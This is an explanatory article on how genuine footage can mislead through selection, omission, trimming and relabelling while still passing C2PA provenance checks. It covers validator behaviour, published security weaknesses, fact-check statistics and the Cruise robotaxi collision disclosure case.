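# Misleading curation of authentic media that passes every provenance check

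## What does it mean to mislead with genuine footage?

Misleading curation is the use of genuine recordings to give an audience a false impression. Someone chooses which photographs, video clips or sensor readings the audience will see, decides where each one begins and ends, and supplies a caption. Editors and propagandists did this long before computers, but it matters more now because camera makers, software firms and newsrooms have begun to attach cryptographic proof of origin to media files. That proof can verify where each file came from, but not whether the selection of files is misleading.

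### A march in 200 clips

Suppose people film a protest march through a city, and 200 of their clips end up in one archive. Every camera signed its clip at the moment of recording, and nobody has altered the files since. Most of the clips show people walking, singing or waiting at the kerb. A few show violence, such as a thrown bottle, a broken shop window or a scuffle with the police. A viewer who was not at the march receives five clips, all of them violent. She checks the files, they all pass, and she concludes that the march was a riot.

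The *curator* is the person or system that decides which items from a larger collection a viewer sees, in what form and in what order. The *pool* is all the genuine items the curator could have shown, here the 200 clips. Watching the whole pool would take six hours and forty minutes, so most viewers need a curator, and selection alone is not a sign of bad faith. A selection misleads when it leaves the viewer with a belief that the whole pool would not support.

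*Provenance* is the recorded history of a file: what made it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. A *digital signature* ties that record to the file. The camera computes a short numerical fingerprint of the file and transforms it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this camera's key signed exactly this file. If someone later changes a single pixel, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for these signed records.

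The viewer in the example carried out *item-level authentication*, checking each file by itself without reference to the pool it came from. Her conclusion about the march also required *completeness*, or at least some knowledge of how far the selection fell short of it. A selection is complete when it includes everything in a defined set. A curator could show everything that one camera recorded at one street corner, which would be complete for that corner but could still give a wrong idea of the march. Even all 200 clips show only what people chose to film, and people may well be more likely to film when something dramatic happens, such as a window breaking.

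### The curator's moves

**Selection** means choosing whole items from the pool. The curator picks five violent clips of the march and sends them without comment. The files are unchanged, so all five signatures stay valid. The curator has asserted nothing, and the viewer herself generalizes from the five clips to the whole march.

**Omission** is the other side of selection, but it is worth naming separately because leaving out one clip can mislead as much as choosing five. Suppose one clip shows police officers pushing into a line of marchers, and another, filmed from across the street, shows a marcher throwing a bottle at those officers half a minute earlier. A curator who shows the push but leaves out the bottle throw changes how viewers understand the push. Again, every file is unaltered, and viewers can't tell from the footage they see that a clip is missing.

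**Cropping** removes part of the frame, so a wide shot of a calm square with one burning litter bin can become a screen full of flames. The camera's original signature doesn't match the cropped file. But if an editor records the crop in the file's provenance and signs the result, the clip passes the check as a file with a declared edit. A camera operator who zooms in on the bin while filming gets nearly the same picture with no edit to declare.

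**Trimming** removes a stretch of time from a recording. If a clip shows a shove and then a punch, the curator can start it at the punch. This changes the file, so passing a provenance check depends on whether someone has openly recorded and signed the edit. A camera operator can get the same effect by pressing record a few seconds late.

**Reordering** comes in two forms. In the first, an editor rearranges material inside a single file, which changes the file. During the 2020 Democratic primaries, Michael Bloomberg's campaign released a video of a debate in which he asked whether anyone else on the stage had started a business. According to Poynter (2020), the campaign followed his question with puzzled faces that the other candidates had made at other moments, added the sound of crickets, and stretched a brief pause to 22 seconds. Media scholar Britt Paris calls a related technique "clipping",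 which Associations Now's *Tech Memo Don't Get Faked Out* (2020) described as breaking recorded speech into snippets and piecing them back together. In the second form, the editor leaves every file unaltered and changes only the order in which viewers see them. If police charged at 3:10 and a window was broken at 3:40, a playlist that shows the window first will suggest that the police were responding to it.

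**Recontextualisation** presents a genuine item as showing another event, time or place. For example, a curator labels a clip from an earlier, rougher march as today's. The file itself does not change. If the signed record includes the date of capture, a viewer who looks it up can catch the false label; otherwise the signature does not help her.

Fact-checkers have terms for much of this. In June 2019 the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column published a guide that sorts manipulated video under six labels, whose definitions VideoNuze reproduced. In First Draft's interview *What's behind the Washington Post's guide to manipulated video*, Glenn Kessler, the column's editor, said he pictured the scheme as a tree with three branches: missing context, deceptive editing and malicious transformation. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web content, has a similar set of codes. The table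 lists the nearest label in each scheme for each move.

| Move | Does the file change? | Nearest label in the *Post*'s guide | Nearest Schema.org code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of whole clips | No | None | None |
| Omission of whole clips | No | None | None |
| Cropping | Yes | Doctoring | *EditedOrCroppedContent* |
| Trimming | Yes | Isolation, or omission | *DecontextualizedContent*, or *EditedOrCroppedContent* |
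| Reordering inside one file | Yes | Splicing | *EditedOrCroppedContent* |
| Reordering separate clips | No | None | None |
| Recontextualisation | No | Misrepresentation | *DecontextualizedContent* |

Trimming has two entries because both schemes distinguish between a brief clip taken from a longer video and a video with large portions cut out. (The *Post*'s "omission" means cutting portions out of a single video, not withholding whole clips.) Under *DecontextualizedContent*, a fact-checker treats the brief clip as *unaltered* video presented misleadingly. This is sensible for fact-checking, since every frame is as the camera recorded it. But the clip is a different file from the one the camera signed, so software that checks the signature can treat it as altered.

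The Schema.org codes for manipulated media have no category for a misleading selection of authentic items. According to *MediaManipulationRatingEnumeration*, the page that lists the codes, a fact-checker applies them to a piece of media as someone shared it in a particular context. This covers more than authenticating the item, because it includes the caption, and the definitions allow a video to be "original" and lack context at the same time. But the codes still rate each piece of media separately. If someone posted five of 200 clips of a march, each complete, correctly dated and honestly captioned, none would earn an adverse code. A fact-checker who wanted to object to the selection would have to stretch "missing context" to cover the 195 clips that nobody had posted.

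### Cheap fakes, and which of them pass

The usual name for low-technology deception, "cheap fake", comes from *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, 2019), a report for the research institute Data & Society. Data & Society credits the September report with coining the term, but MIT's *Slowing down footage* quotes a *Slate* article from that June, also by Paris and Donovan, with "cheapfakes" in its title. Some writers prefer "shallowfakes". The report defines a deepfake as a video altered with machine learning to blend or generate human faces and bodies, and a cheap fake as an audiovisual manipulation made with cheaper, more accessible software, or with none.

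Paris and Donovan arranged the techniques along a spectrum. At one end are deepfakes, which need the most computing and which the fewest people can make. Towards the other end, the techniques become less sophisticated and more people can use them. The spectrum ends with lookalikes and footage of one event relabelled as another, which nearly anyone can produce. Although relabelled footage is easy to make, they observed that it is even harder to detect by technical forensics, because "there are no pixels out of order".

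They concluded from this that recordings have never proved anything on their own, because it takes social effort by people and institutions for a recording to count as evidence. A purely technological response to fakes will therefore fall short, they argued, and may also give a small group of experts the power to decide what is true. They support this with a history of cases spanning decades, which is good evidence that deception does not require advanced tools. But the history doesn't include rates, so it doesn't show whether relabelling misleads more people than machine-made video does.

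The spectrum measures effort and access, but anyone who relies on provenance needs to distinguish cheap fakes that alter the file from those that do not.

The best-known example of an altered file is a May 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Someone slowed real footage of her at a Center for American Progress conference so that she seemed to slur her words. *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* (Harwell, 2019) gave the speed as 75 percent of the original, which turns a three-second phrase into a four-second one. The Associated Press (2019) confirmed the slowing by comparing the clip with C-SPAN's footage of the same event, but by then the altered version had millions of views. Under Schema.org's categories, a change of speed would count as *TransformedContent*, as would dubbing and deepfakes. If C-SPAN's cameras had signed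 their footage, the slowed copy would not have matched the signature.

Relabelled footage, by contrast, passes the same test. Paris and Donovan describe a video that motivated violence in rural India after manipulators misstated when it was filmed and what it showed, to support false claims of child kidnapping. An investigator who compared such a video with the original recording would have found no difference, since only the accompanying story was false. A signature on the original would have stayed valid on every copy that people forwarded unaltered.

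Many actual cases combine editing with a false label. BOOM's *India Is Teeming With Cheapfakes, Deepfakes Could Make It Worse* describes a video that people in India circulated in 2017 as CCTV footage of a kidnapping. It was an edited version of a Pakistani public awareness advertisement about missing children. The edit would have broken a signature, but the false label alone would not have. The advertisement also shows a limit of the word "genuine", because a camera signs an acted scene just as it signs a real one. Staged footage and lookalikes can therefore pass a provenance check too, though in those cases the deception is in what was filmed rather than in which clips were chosen.

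Provenance checks therefore pass cheap fakes that leave the file unaltered, as well as edits that someone has openly recorded and signed. The Pelosi video could have passed if its maker had declared the change of speed, but any viewer who read the record would then have known about the manipulation. A declared crop or trim is more likely to mislead even those viewers, because news editors constantly crop and trim for good reasons, and a viewer who learns that a clip has lost its first forty seconds still does not know what was in them.

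### Selection without a plan to deceive

People often curate footage misleadingly without planning to deceive anyone. On 27 October 1968, opponents of the Vietnam War marched through London. *Social conflict and the media* (Cable, 2014) puts attendance at roughly 100,000 and summarises a 1970 study by James Halloran and colleagues of the press coverage. After the student protests in Paris that May, politicians and newspapers expected violence, and in the days before the march the press carried stories of suspected violent plots. The march was less violent than predicted, but the press still concentrated on a small minority and contrasted it with the peaceful majority.

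*Violence Erupts In London March* (Associated Press, 1968) reported a count of 30,000 students and described about 7,000 marchers who crowded into Grosvenor Square, by the US Embassy, and threw firecrackers and smoke bombs. That is a little under a quarter of the march by the agency's own count, but 7 percent by Cable's. The reporter may have described the square quite accurately, but the reader's idea of the whole march still depends on a total on which the sources differ by a factor of three.

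Ordinary news judgement is enough to make genuine footage misleading. Cable quotes the sociologists William Gamson and David Meyer, who argued that burning tyres make better television than orderly marches, and adds that protesters know this and plan their actions accordingly. The pressure of live coverage has a similar effect. During the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, a writer for the Columbia Journalism Review sat in CBS's central control room to watch editors turn the incoming material into the single stream of images that tens of millions of people would see. CBS had sent some 800 people to cover that summer's conventions, and most of what its cameras captured could not go on air, whatever the editors' motives.

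Whether a selection of footage misleads depends on the question the viewer uses it to answer, so a selection heavy with violence does not mislead about everything. Cable also reports research by Kevin DeLuca and Jennifer Peeples on the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. They found that the violent images drew more attention to the issues and opened up debate about the organisation's policies. A viewer of that coverage could have greatly overestimated how many protesters were violent and still understood better than before what the protesters wanted.

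Two curators with different motives could pick the same five clips from the 200. One dislikes the marchers and picks the clips that will do them the most harm. The other has ten minutes before a deadline and picks the most striking ones. The viewer gets identical files with identical valid signatures, so examining them cannot reveal which curator chose them. If she knows nothing about who sent them, she will make the same mistake in either case. The curator's motive matters afterwards, when people decide whom to blame and what to repair. The hurried curator will probably accept a better sample if somebody offers one, but the hostile curator will choose five other clips that pass whatever check the viewer has adopted.

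## What does a valid Content Credential establish?

A *Content Credential*, or *manifest*, is a signed record attached to a single photo, video or sound recording under the C2PA standard. If a viewer's software validates a clip's manifest, she learns that the record belongs to that file and that nobody has changed the file's protected parts since it was signed. If the signer is on a recognised list, she also learns which camera or program signed it. She can then read any edits and capture details in the record. These can reveal some of what the curator did, but not the choice of clips.

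### Making the record

Take one of the 200 clips of the march. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification (version 2.2, May 2025), describes how a camera that supports the standard produces a signed file:

1. The camera writes a set of *assertions*, each a single statement about the file. One might give the make of the camera. Another has to state that the camera created this recording rather than opening an existing one.
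2. The camera computes the file's fingerprint, or *hash*, and stores it as a further assertion. This *hard binding* ties the record to these exact bytes. The camera's maker can leave some stretches of the file out of the calculation, which C2PA calls *exclusion ranges*.
3. The camera lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with its secret key.
4. The camera bundles the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds it in the file.

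A claim separates the assertions that the signer vouches for from those that the signer's software gathered from elsewhere. Both are in the same signed record, but C2PA does not attribute the gathered assertions to the signer.

The camera can also add a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service (a *timestamp authority*) certifies when it received the signature. A camera that is offline when it signs the file can't get one. Software can add a timestamp later, but this proves only that the file existed by then.

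When someone opens the clip in editing software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. The history should grow with every edit, as long as every program used supports the standard.

### Checking the record

A *validator* is a program that checks manifests. Under version 2.3 of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), it recomputes the file's hash, compares the result with the stored one, verifies the signature and tests whether each assertion follows the rules. It also checks the manifests of any source files. A manifest can reach three levels:

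- **Well-Formed:** its contents follow the specification's rules.
- **Valid:** it is Well-Formed, nobody has modified it since the signing, the signature verifies and dates from within the lifetime of the signer's certificate, and the validator has not rejected that certificate as revoked.
- **Trusted:** it is Valid, and the validator accepts the certificate or the organisation that issued it.

A certificate links a signing key to its holder. C2PA uses the X.509 format, as secure websites do, because it preferred established technology to inventing its own (C2PA, 2025). The coalition publishes a *trust list* of certificate issuers. Validator makers may extend it, and users can keep their own list of signers they trust. A manifest from an unknown signer can therefore be Valid without being Trusted.

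The coalition's list covers certificates issued to hardware and software, not to people. When C2PA introduced the list in version 2.0 (January 2024), it also removed the field that named the people behind an edit. The signature on a clip of a march can show what kind of camera recorded it, but not who held the camera or who later sent the clip to the viewer.

By design, none of these checks assesses what the picture shows. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". The specifications should be used only to determine whether the assertions are "associated with the underlying asset, correctly formed, and free from tampering". There is a case for this restraint, since a coalition of large companies that made such judgments could easily become the small, powerful group of experts that Paris and Donovan warned about. But it also means that a clip of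 a thrown bottle and a clip of people singing get the same result, whatever somebody uses them to suggest.

### What editing the record can hold

Software that follows the standard records edits as *actions*. Version 2.2 defines about thirty, and four of them cover most of what a curator might do to a file:

- *c2pa.cropped*: cutting away part of the picture
- *c2pa.trimmed*: removing a stretch of time
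- *c2pa.changedSpeed*: speeding up or slowing down a video or audio track, as in the Pelosi video
- *c2pa.placed*: adding one or more other files to this one

C2PA calls a source file an *ingredient* and records how it relates to the new file. *parentOf* marks a file that somebody opened and changed to make the new one, and *componentOf* marks one of several parts of the new file. In one of the specification's examples, a newspaper's media editor opens a photojournalist's signed photo, crops it and darkens the edges. The new photo's record has a *parentOf* link to the original and lists both edits.

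Suppose the curator imports the five violent clips of the march into a blank project and exports a single film. The record shows that the film began as a new file and that the curator placed five clips in it, with a *componentOf* link for each. If the clips were signed, the viewer can check each clip's manifest and perhaps see that they came from five cameras. The other 195 clips do not appear because an ingredient is, by definition, something that went into the film.

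The standard comes closest to recording an omission with an action called *c2pa.removed*, for taking a component out. The action must refer to an earlier manifest that lists the component. It could therefore reveal that a curator cut the bottle throw from a film that once included it, but not that a curator never imported the clip.

The records also vary in detail. Software can, but need not, record which frames or which area of the picture an edit affected. It can give a time for each action, but C2PA treats that time as untrusted, and the actions are not necessarily listed in the order they happened. Software may also use a general label such as *c2pa.edited*, or *c2pa.unknown* if it can't tell what happened. One accurate record might therefore show that an editor removed the first forty seconds of a clip, while another shows only that the clip was trimmed.

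A file that links to its source carries the source's manifest, usually with a small preview image, but not the source footage. A validator can therefore verify the source's signature but can't check the footage against the hash in the manifest. A viewer who sees that somebody trimmed a clip still has to find the longer version to know what is missing. If anyone publishes that version, the viewer can use the hash to confirm that it is the right one.

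The list of actions may be incomplete. If the *allActionsIncluded* field is set to true, the signer is declaring that the list includes every action performed on the file. If it is false or absent, a reader may assume that there were other edits.

These details come from version 2.2. According to its list of changes, version 2.3 adds several actions and recommends that every record of actions set *allActionsIncluded* to true or false. The list doesn't mention the removal of any action described here. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026. Google (2026) notes in a comment in its code for that version that software must give the field a value "to be considered conformant". This suggests that the recommendation has become a requirement, although a value of false would apparently satisfy it.

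A value of true helps anyone worried about a hidden crop, but a validator can confirm only that the signer made the declaration, not that it is correct. The field also covers only what happened to this one file, so the curator of the five-clip film could honestly set it to true.

### What a validator reports for each move

The table shows how these rules apply to the moves from the first section, assuming that the camera signed each clip and the curator left the manifests in place.

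| Move | Validator's result | What the viewer can find in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of whole clips | Every clip passes | Nothing about the rest of the pool |
| Omission of whole clips | Every remaining clip passes | Nothing about the missing clip |
| Cropping or trimming, not recorded | The file fails, because the hash does not match | That the file changed, but not how |
| Cropping, recorded | The file passes | The crop, and a link to the original's manifest |
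| Trimming, recorded | The file passes | The trim, sometimes with its start and end |
| Reordering inside one file, recorded | The file passes | The source clips, and their times if recorded |
| Reordering separate clips | Every clip passes | The true order, if the clips carry reliable times |
| Recontextualisation | The file passes | A conflict with the caption, if the record has a date or place |
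| Zooming in or starting late while filming | The file passes | No edit, because none took place |

Viewers see recorded crops and trims only if they look at the details. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends that verification sites show where in a file the edits occurred, with previews of the source files where possible. It also recommends that social media platforms let users download the complete manifest. Previews could be quite effective for a crop, since the wide shot would show that the burning bin stood in a calm square. They would help less with a trim, because one still image can't show what happened in the forty missing seconds.

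Signed times can help a viewer detect reordered clips, even when every file is intact. If a playlist shows the broken window before the police charge that preceded it, a viewer can recover the actual order by comparing the two clips' signed times. This takes more effort than checking that each clip passes validation, and neither validation result would prompt her to do it.

Date and place are the best defence against recontextualisation, but a record may lack a reliable date or place. C2PA strongly encourages software makers to let people control what the record includes. A location could endanger someone who films a protest, so its absence is not evidence of deceit.

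A more determined curator can remove the original manifest and sign a new one. C2PA's implementation guidance describes such a case. Alice films civil unrest, signs the video and stores a copy of its manifest in a repository that news organisations share. Several years later, Mallory strips the manifest from her video, attaches his own and presents the footage as recent unrest. Bob, a news producer, is suspicious, so he computes a *soft binding*, a fingerprint that can still match a video after re-encoding, and searches the repository. He finds Alice's manifest, sees that its timestamp is earlier than Mallory's, and rejects the video.

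This works because Alice chose to store her manifest, Bob had access to the repository, and he was suspicious enough to search. If any of these had been missing, Mallory's manifest might have been the only record anyone saw. The guidance discourages replacing a manifest but doesn't forbid it, because a publisher may have legitimate reasons to remove the capture details and leave only its own information. Many genuine files have no manifest because platforms that don't support the standard often strip it.

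Choosing some clips and omitting others leaves no record to strip or forge, because the curator chooses after the cameras have signed the clips. The curator's software could mark the five clips with *c2pa.published*, the action for releasing a file to a wider audience, but C2PA has no equivalent for the clips left in the archive. C2PA also supports signing a collection of files as a unit and, since version 2.3, signing live video. Whether either can prove that nothing was left out is a separate question.

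### How reliable are the date and the place?

Signed dates and locations expose relabelled footage only if nobody can change them unnoticed. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that people can do this in some cases. Most of the eleven researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the US National Security Agency. They describe their work as the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. It covers versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, as well as cameras and validators in use.

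A Content Credential's timestamp protects the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. The researchers did this to an image, and Verify, a validator from the Content Authenticity Initiative, displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

Timestamp replacement is particularly relevant to recycled footage. An honest timestamp authority certifies the present time, so the easiest replacement makes an old file look newer, which is what a curator relabeling old footage wants. Version 2.3 should limit this somewhat, because it requires the signature to date from within the lifetime of the signer's certificate. A repository copy of the manifest, like Alice's, would also make the attack harder, because the forger would have to change the timestamp there too.

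At least one phone, Google's Pixel 10 Pro, left a photo's GPS coordinates unprotected by placing them in an exclusion range, a part of the file that the hash does not cover. The researchers replaced the coordinates with false ones. Proofmode Verify, a validator that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard, did not detect the change and displayed the false location. C2PA allows exclusion ranges partly for privacy, so that people can delete a location after taking a picture. But anyone who can delete a location without invalidating the hash can also replace it. The researchers propose handling such deletions with additional signatures instead.

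The third problem is that validators may not show that a certificate has been revoked. When a key is compromised, the issuer is supposed to revoke its certificate so that validators stop accepting it. Adam Horshack showed that he could get a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later tested the image, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked. Anyone who can misuse a camera's key this way could also give an old or staged picture a new capture record that appears genuine.

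Under the C2PA specification, a manifest counts as Valid if the validator has not rejected its certificate as revoked. Checking for revocation is optional, so a manifest with a revoked certificate can still count as Valid if the validator skips the check. C2PA also forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, on the grounds that they can be large and slow to download, and relies instead on queries about individual certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that the lists would protect users' privacy better than the queries do.

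They also found the opposite failure, in which a genuine file stops passing validation. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. This is a serious weakness for footage that someone may recycle years later, because the original's signed record may no longer validate when a fact-checker needs it.

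These tests show that the attacks are possible on particular files, devices and validators, but not how often anyone uses them to deceive. The researchers found no fault with the underlying cryptography, but they object to how the specification puts it together. They conclude that C2PA is promising but that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. For a viewer checking a caption, a mismatch with the record is therefore a good reason for suspicion, while a match is weaker evidence that the caption is right.

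C2PA has acted on some of the criticism. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Young and colleagues write that with version 2.3, C2PA's certification programme began to set security levels for signing certificates, so that validators could tell well-protected devices from weaker ones. How much this helps depends on enforcement. Young and colleagues write that the programme enforces the levels, whereas Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification rests largely on what companies report about their own products.

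### Trusting the signer

Young and colleagues at Microsoft write that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. They also conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance without built-in secure hardware. Their caution carries some weight because Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success.

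Their report is mainly about telling AI-generated media from camera recordings, and trust in the signer is a sensible test for that. All 200 clips of the march would pass it. Trusting the signer also works when a newsroom signs a finished film, because the newsroom is then vouching for the choice of clips as well as the footage. But the viewer who received five separate files has only the cameras' signatures, which she may be right to trust, and none from the curator who chose the clips.

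## How common is it, and what do documented cases show?

In the largest study of fact-checked images, false context was more common than alteration. AI-generated media have spread since then, but recent counts don't show whether they are now more common than genuine footage with a false label. None of these counts measures misleading by omission alone, so the evidence for that comes from individual cases. In one, a robotaxi company showed journalists a clip that ended just before its car hit a pedestrian. In another, a BBC film joined two parts of a Donald Trump speech that were almost an hour apart.

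### What fact-checkers have counted

*AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) analyses claims from 135,838 English-language fact checks, the latest from November 2023. The researchers found the fact checks through ClaimReview, tags that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that software can read the claim and the verdict. Seven of the eleven authors work at Google, and the rest work at fact-checking organisations and Duke University.

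A team of 83 raters in India and the United States classified the claims in stages. They first decided whether each claim depended on a picture, video or sound recording, meaning the claim would make no sense or be much weaker without it. If the claim used an image and the fact check linked to the original post, live or archived, they then recorded how the image misled. The raters had to accept the fact-checker's findings and not investigate for themselves.

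About 80 percent of recent claims depended on media of some kind. For images, the study distinguishes three main kinds of manipulation:

- **Content manipulation:** someone alters the picture or generates it from scratch.
- **Context manipulation:** someone gives a false account of what the picture shows or where it came from. The picture itself is often untouched.
- **Text-based images:** the false claim is in words on the image, and whatever else the image shows doesn't matter.

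Context manipulations were the most common of the three types in every period with enough data, and simple methods were still the majority when data collection ended in November 2023. AI-generated images were very rare until early 2023, then within months became nearly as common as ordinary photo-editing among content manipulations. Even after that rise, content manipulations remained less common than context manipulations.

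These results don't show how many of the files would pass a provenance check. In most of the context manipulations, someone had written the false description on the image. That changes the file, so a camera's signature would no longer match it unless the editor had recorded the change. Many of the images were also screenshots, which are new files. Untouched pictures with false captions must therefore be less common than false context as a whole, and the study gives no separate figure for them.

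The detailed ratings cover only still images. Videos overtook images in 2022 and eventually appeared in more than 60 percent of the claims that used media, so the study does not show how most of the recent media misled. The study is also limited to English, and the image ratings cover only posts that raters could still open, live or in an archived copy. Dufour and colleagues expect that more harmful posts are more likely to disappear.

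The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) publishes monthly totals for 2025 and 2026 from a network of fact-checking organisations. *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (EDMO, 2025) was followed by another record in December. *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (EDMO, 2026) reports that 38 organisations produced 1,605 fact checks that December. According to the French edition of that brief (EDMO, 2026), 252 of them, or 16 percent, dealt with content made or altered with AI. The share fell in May 2026, then rose by four percentage points in June to 15 percent, or 210 of 1,361 fact checks (EDMO, 2026).

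The other 84 or 85 percent includes relabelled footage, written claims with no media, conventional photo-editing and misquotation, and the totals don't separate them. If 80 percent of these fact checks depended on media, as in the earlier study, AI would account for roughly a fifth of the media-based cases. This estimate is rough because the two sources cover different languages and organisations. It suggests that most misleading media in the European fact checks was still made without AI, but relabelled footage could be anywhere from a small part of that non-AI media to nearly all of it.

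A survey by the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa has a similar limitation. It drew on 1,294 fact checks in at least ten languages and found that 81.2 percent of the disinformation cases involving AI dated from January 2024 to March 2026 (Agência Brasil, 2026). This is good evidence that such cases have become more frequent, but the survey compares them with earlier AI cases, not with relabelled footage.

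Fact-checkers' interests also affect the numbers. Dufour and colleagues counted the separate fact checks each image received and found a sharp spike for AI-generated images in early 2023, around when a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral. EDMO attributes the rise in June 2026 mostly to a fad for AI-generated "fan cams", many of them sexualised, during the men's football World Cup. A single fad can apparently move the monthly share by several points, so one or two months of figures are weak evidence of a trend.

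### Why the counts miss omission

Fact-checkers usually start with a claim they can disprove, but a selection of authentic clips, like the five from the march, contains no such claim unless somebody adds a false caption.

Omission is also harder to find. Fact-checkers often expose a relabelled photograph with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of the picture online. That search can't find a clip that nobody has published. Even if the missing clip is public, a fact-checker must suspect that it exists and then spend time comparing it with the version in circulation.

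The design of the 2024 study narrows the count further. Dufour and colleagues discarded fact checks that covered more than one claim or did not find the claim false or misleading. Raters also left out claims that a fact-checker had judged "possibly true" or "unclear", which are likely verdicts when every item in a selection is accurate. The study includes claims that omit necessary context, but in a residual category that also covers false statements about who made an image.

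Fact-check data therefore probably undercount omission, by an amount that can't be estimated from the data. The known cases are also unusual, because somebody had access to a longer recording and noticed the difference. In both cases below, the responsible organisation had the fuller version all along.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

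The car's cameras recorded the whole collision, and the later dispute was about how much of the footage Cruise had shown to outsiders and what it had told them. The most detailed account is by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that GM and Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The investigators interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They identified at least six versions of the footage:

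| Version | What it showed | Who saw it outside Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, one camera | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian | Nobody, as far as the investigators could tell |
| 12 seconds | The same impact, and the pedestrian landing in front of the Cruise car | Probably nobody |
| 14 seconds | The Cruise car hitting her, but not the dragging | Police |
| 21 seconds, slowed down | The Nissan's impact, ending just before the Cruise car hit her | Journalists |
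| 45 seconds, nine cameras | The whole collision, including the dragging | Several agencies, though some may not have seen all of it |
| About nine minutes, six cameras | A minute before the collision to the emergency response, without the clearest views of the dragging | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |

According to the investigators, executives wanted the first cuts to show that the Nissan had hit the woman first, not to hide the dragging. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, made the four-second version at 1:06 a.m. Employees said he also wanted to avoid showing her injuries. The longest footage they had at the time lasted 14 seconds and stopped before the dragging.

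An engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and staff received a link to the 45-second video at 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company began briefing officials that morning.

#### What journalists saw

The clip for journalists was genuine footage, apart from the change of speed, and it correctly showed that a human driver had started the accident. But viewers could not tell from it that the Cruise car had hit the woman or dragged her. Cruise also gave reporters a background statement that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The people who drafted the statement did not yet know about the dragging, but the company did not correct the public account once it knew.

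A *Forbes* reporter later asked to see the video because a local politician had alleged that the car dragged the woman. Cruise decided not to respond. One employee involved in the press statements argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". *Forbes* published the allegation on 6 October, apparently the first public report of the dragging.

#### What regulators saw

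Cruise's staff planned instead to play the 45-second video for regulators and answer any questions, on the theory that "the video speaks for itself". Before a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer about it but did not plan to raise the subject.

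The video kept freezing or going blank during the meeting because of a poor internet connection. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, also paused it after the first impact to take questions and, according to at least two people present, did not restart it. The regulators left without learning about the dragging. Cruise sent them the full file at 1:40 p.m. the same day.

Less than an hour later, Cruise submitted a written report to NHTSA that did not mention the dragging, although the instructions asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A second report, on 10 October, also left it out, so NHTSA had a complete video of the event but an incomplete written account. The third report, on 3 November, described the dragging, after GM pressed Cruise to include it.

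Cruise and the DMV still disagreed weeks later about which video Wood had played for the department on 3 October. Most Cruise employees at the meeting remembered seeing the full version, but the agenda linked to the 12-second one. DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not settle the question.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played the full version but that connection problems might well have hidden the end. When Cruise brought its nine-minute, six-camera video to a later meeting on 13 October, a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for "the 9 camera view". This suggests that the department had seen at least part of the full version, but it doesn't show that the video had played to the end.

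San Francisco's transport, fire and police officials saw the 45-second video on the afternoon of 3 October without technical problems. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it had. A Cruise employee who was also seeing the footage for the first time compared the moment the car started moving again to a "jolt of lightning". Viewers could evidently recognise the movement without narration if the video played properly, although the officials may also have been more attentive or asked for more replays.

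Cruise briefed the CPUC only by telephone that day and did not mention the dragging. The employee who made the call said he had offered to show the video, but the CPUC analyst did not recall an offer. Cruise supplied the full file on 19 October, with a written answer that mentioned the attempt to pull over but not the woman under the car.

#### How Cruise explained it

The DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because the company had failed to disclose the second movement.

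Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise severely but accepted much of its explanation. It found that staff had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the full video, and that the evidence so far did not establish that they meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and judgement, an "us versus them" attitude and too much focus on correcting the press. It did not accept some employees' view that the written report to NHTSA needed to cover only the collision.

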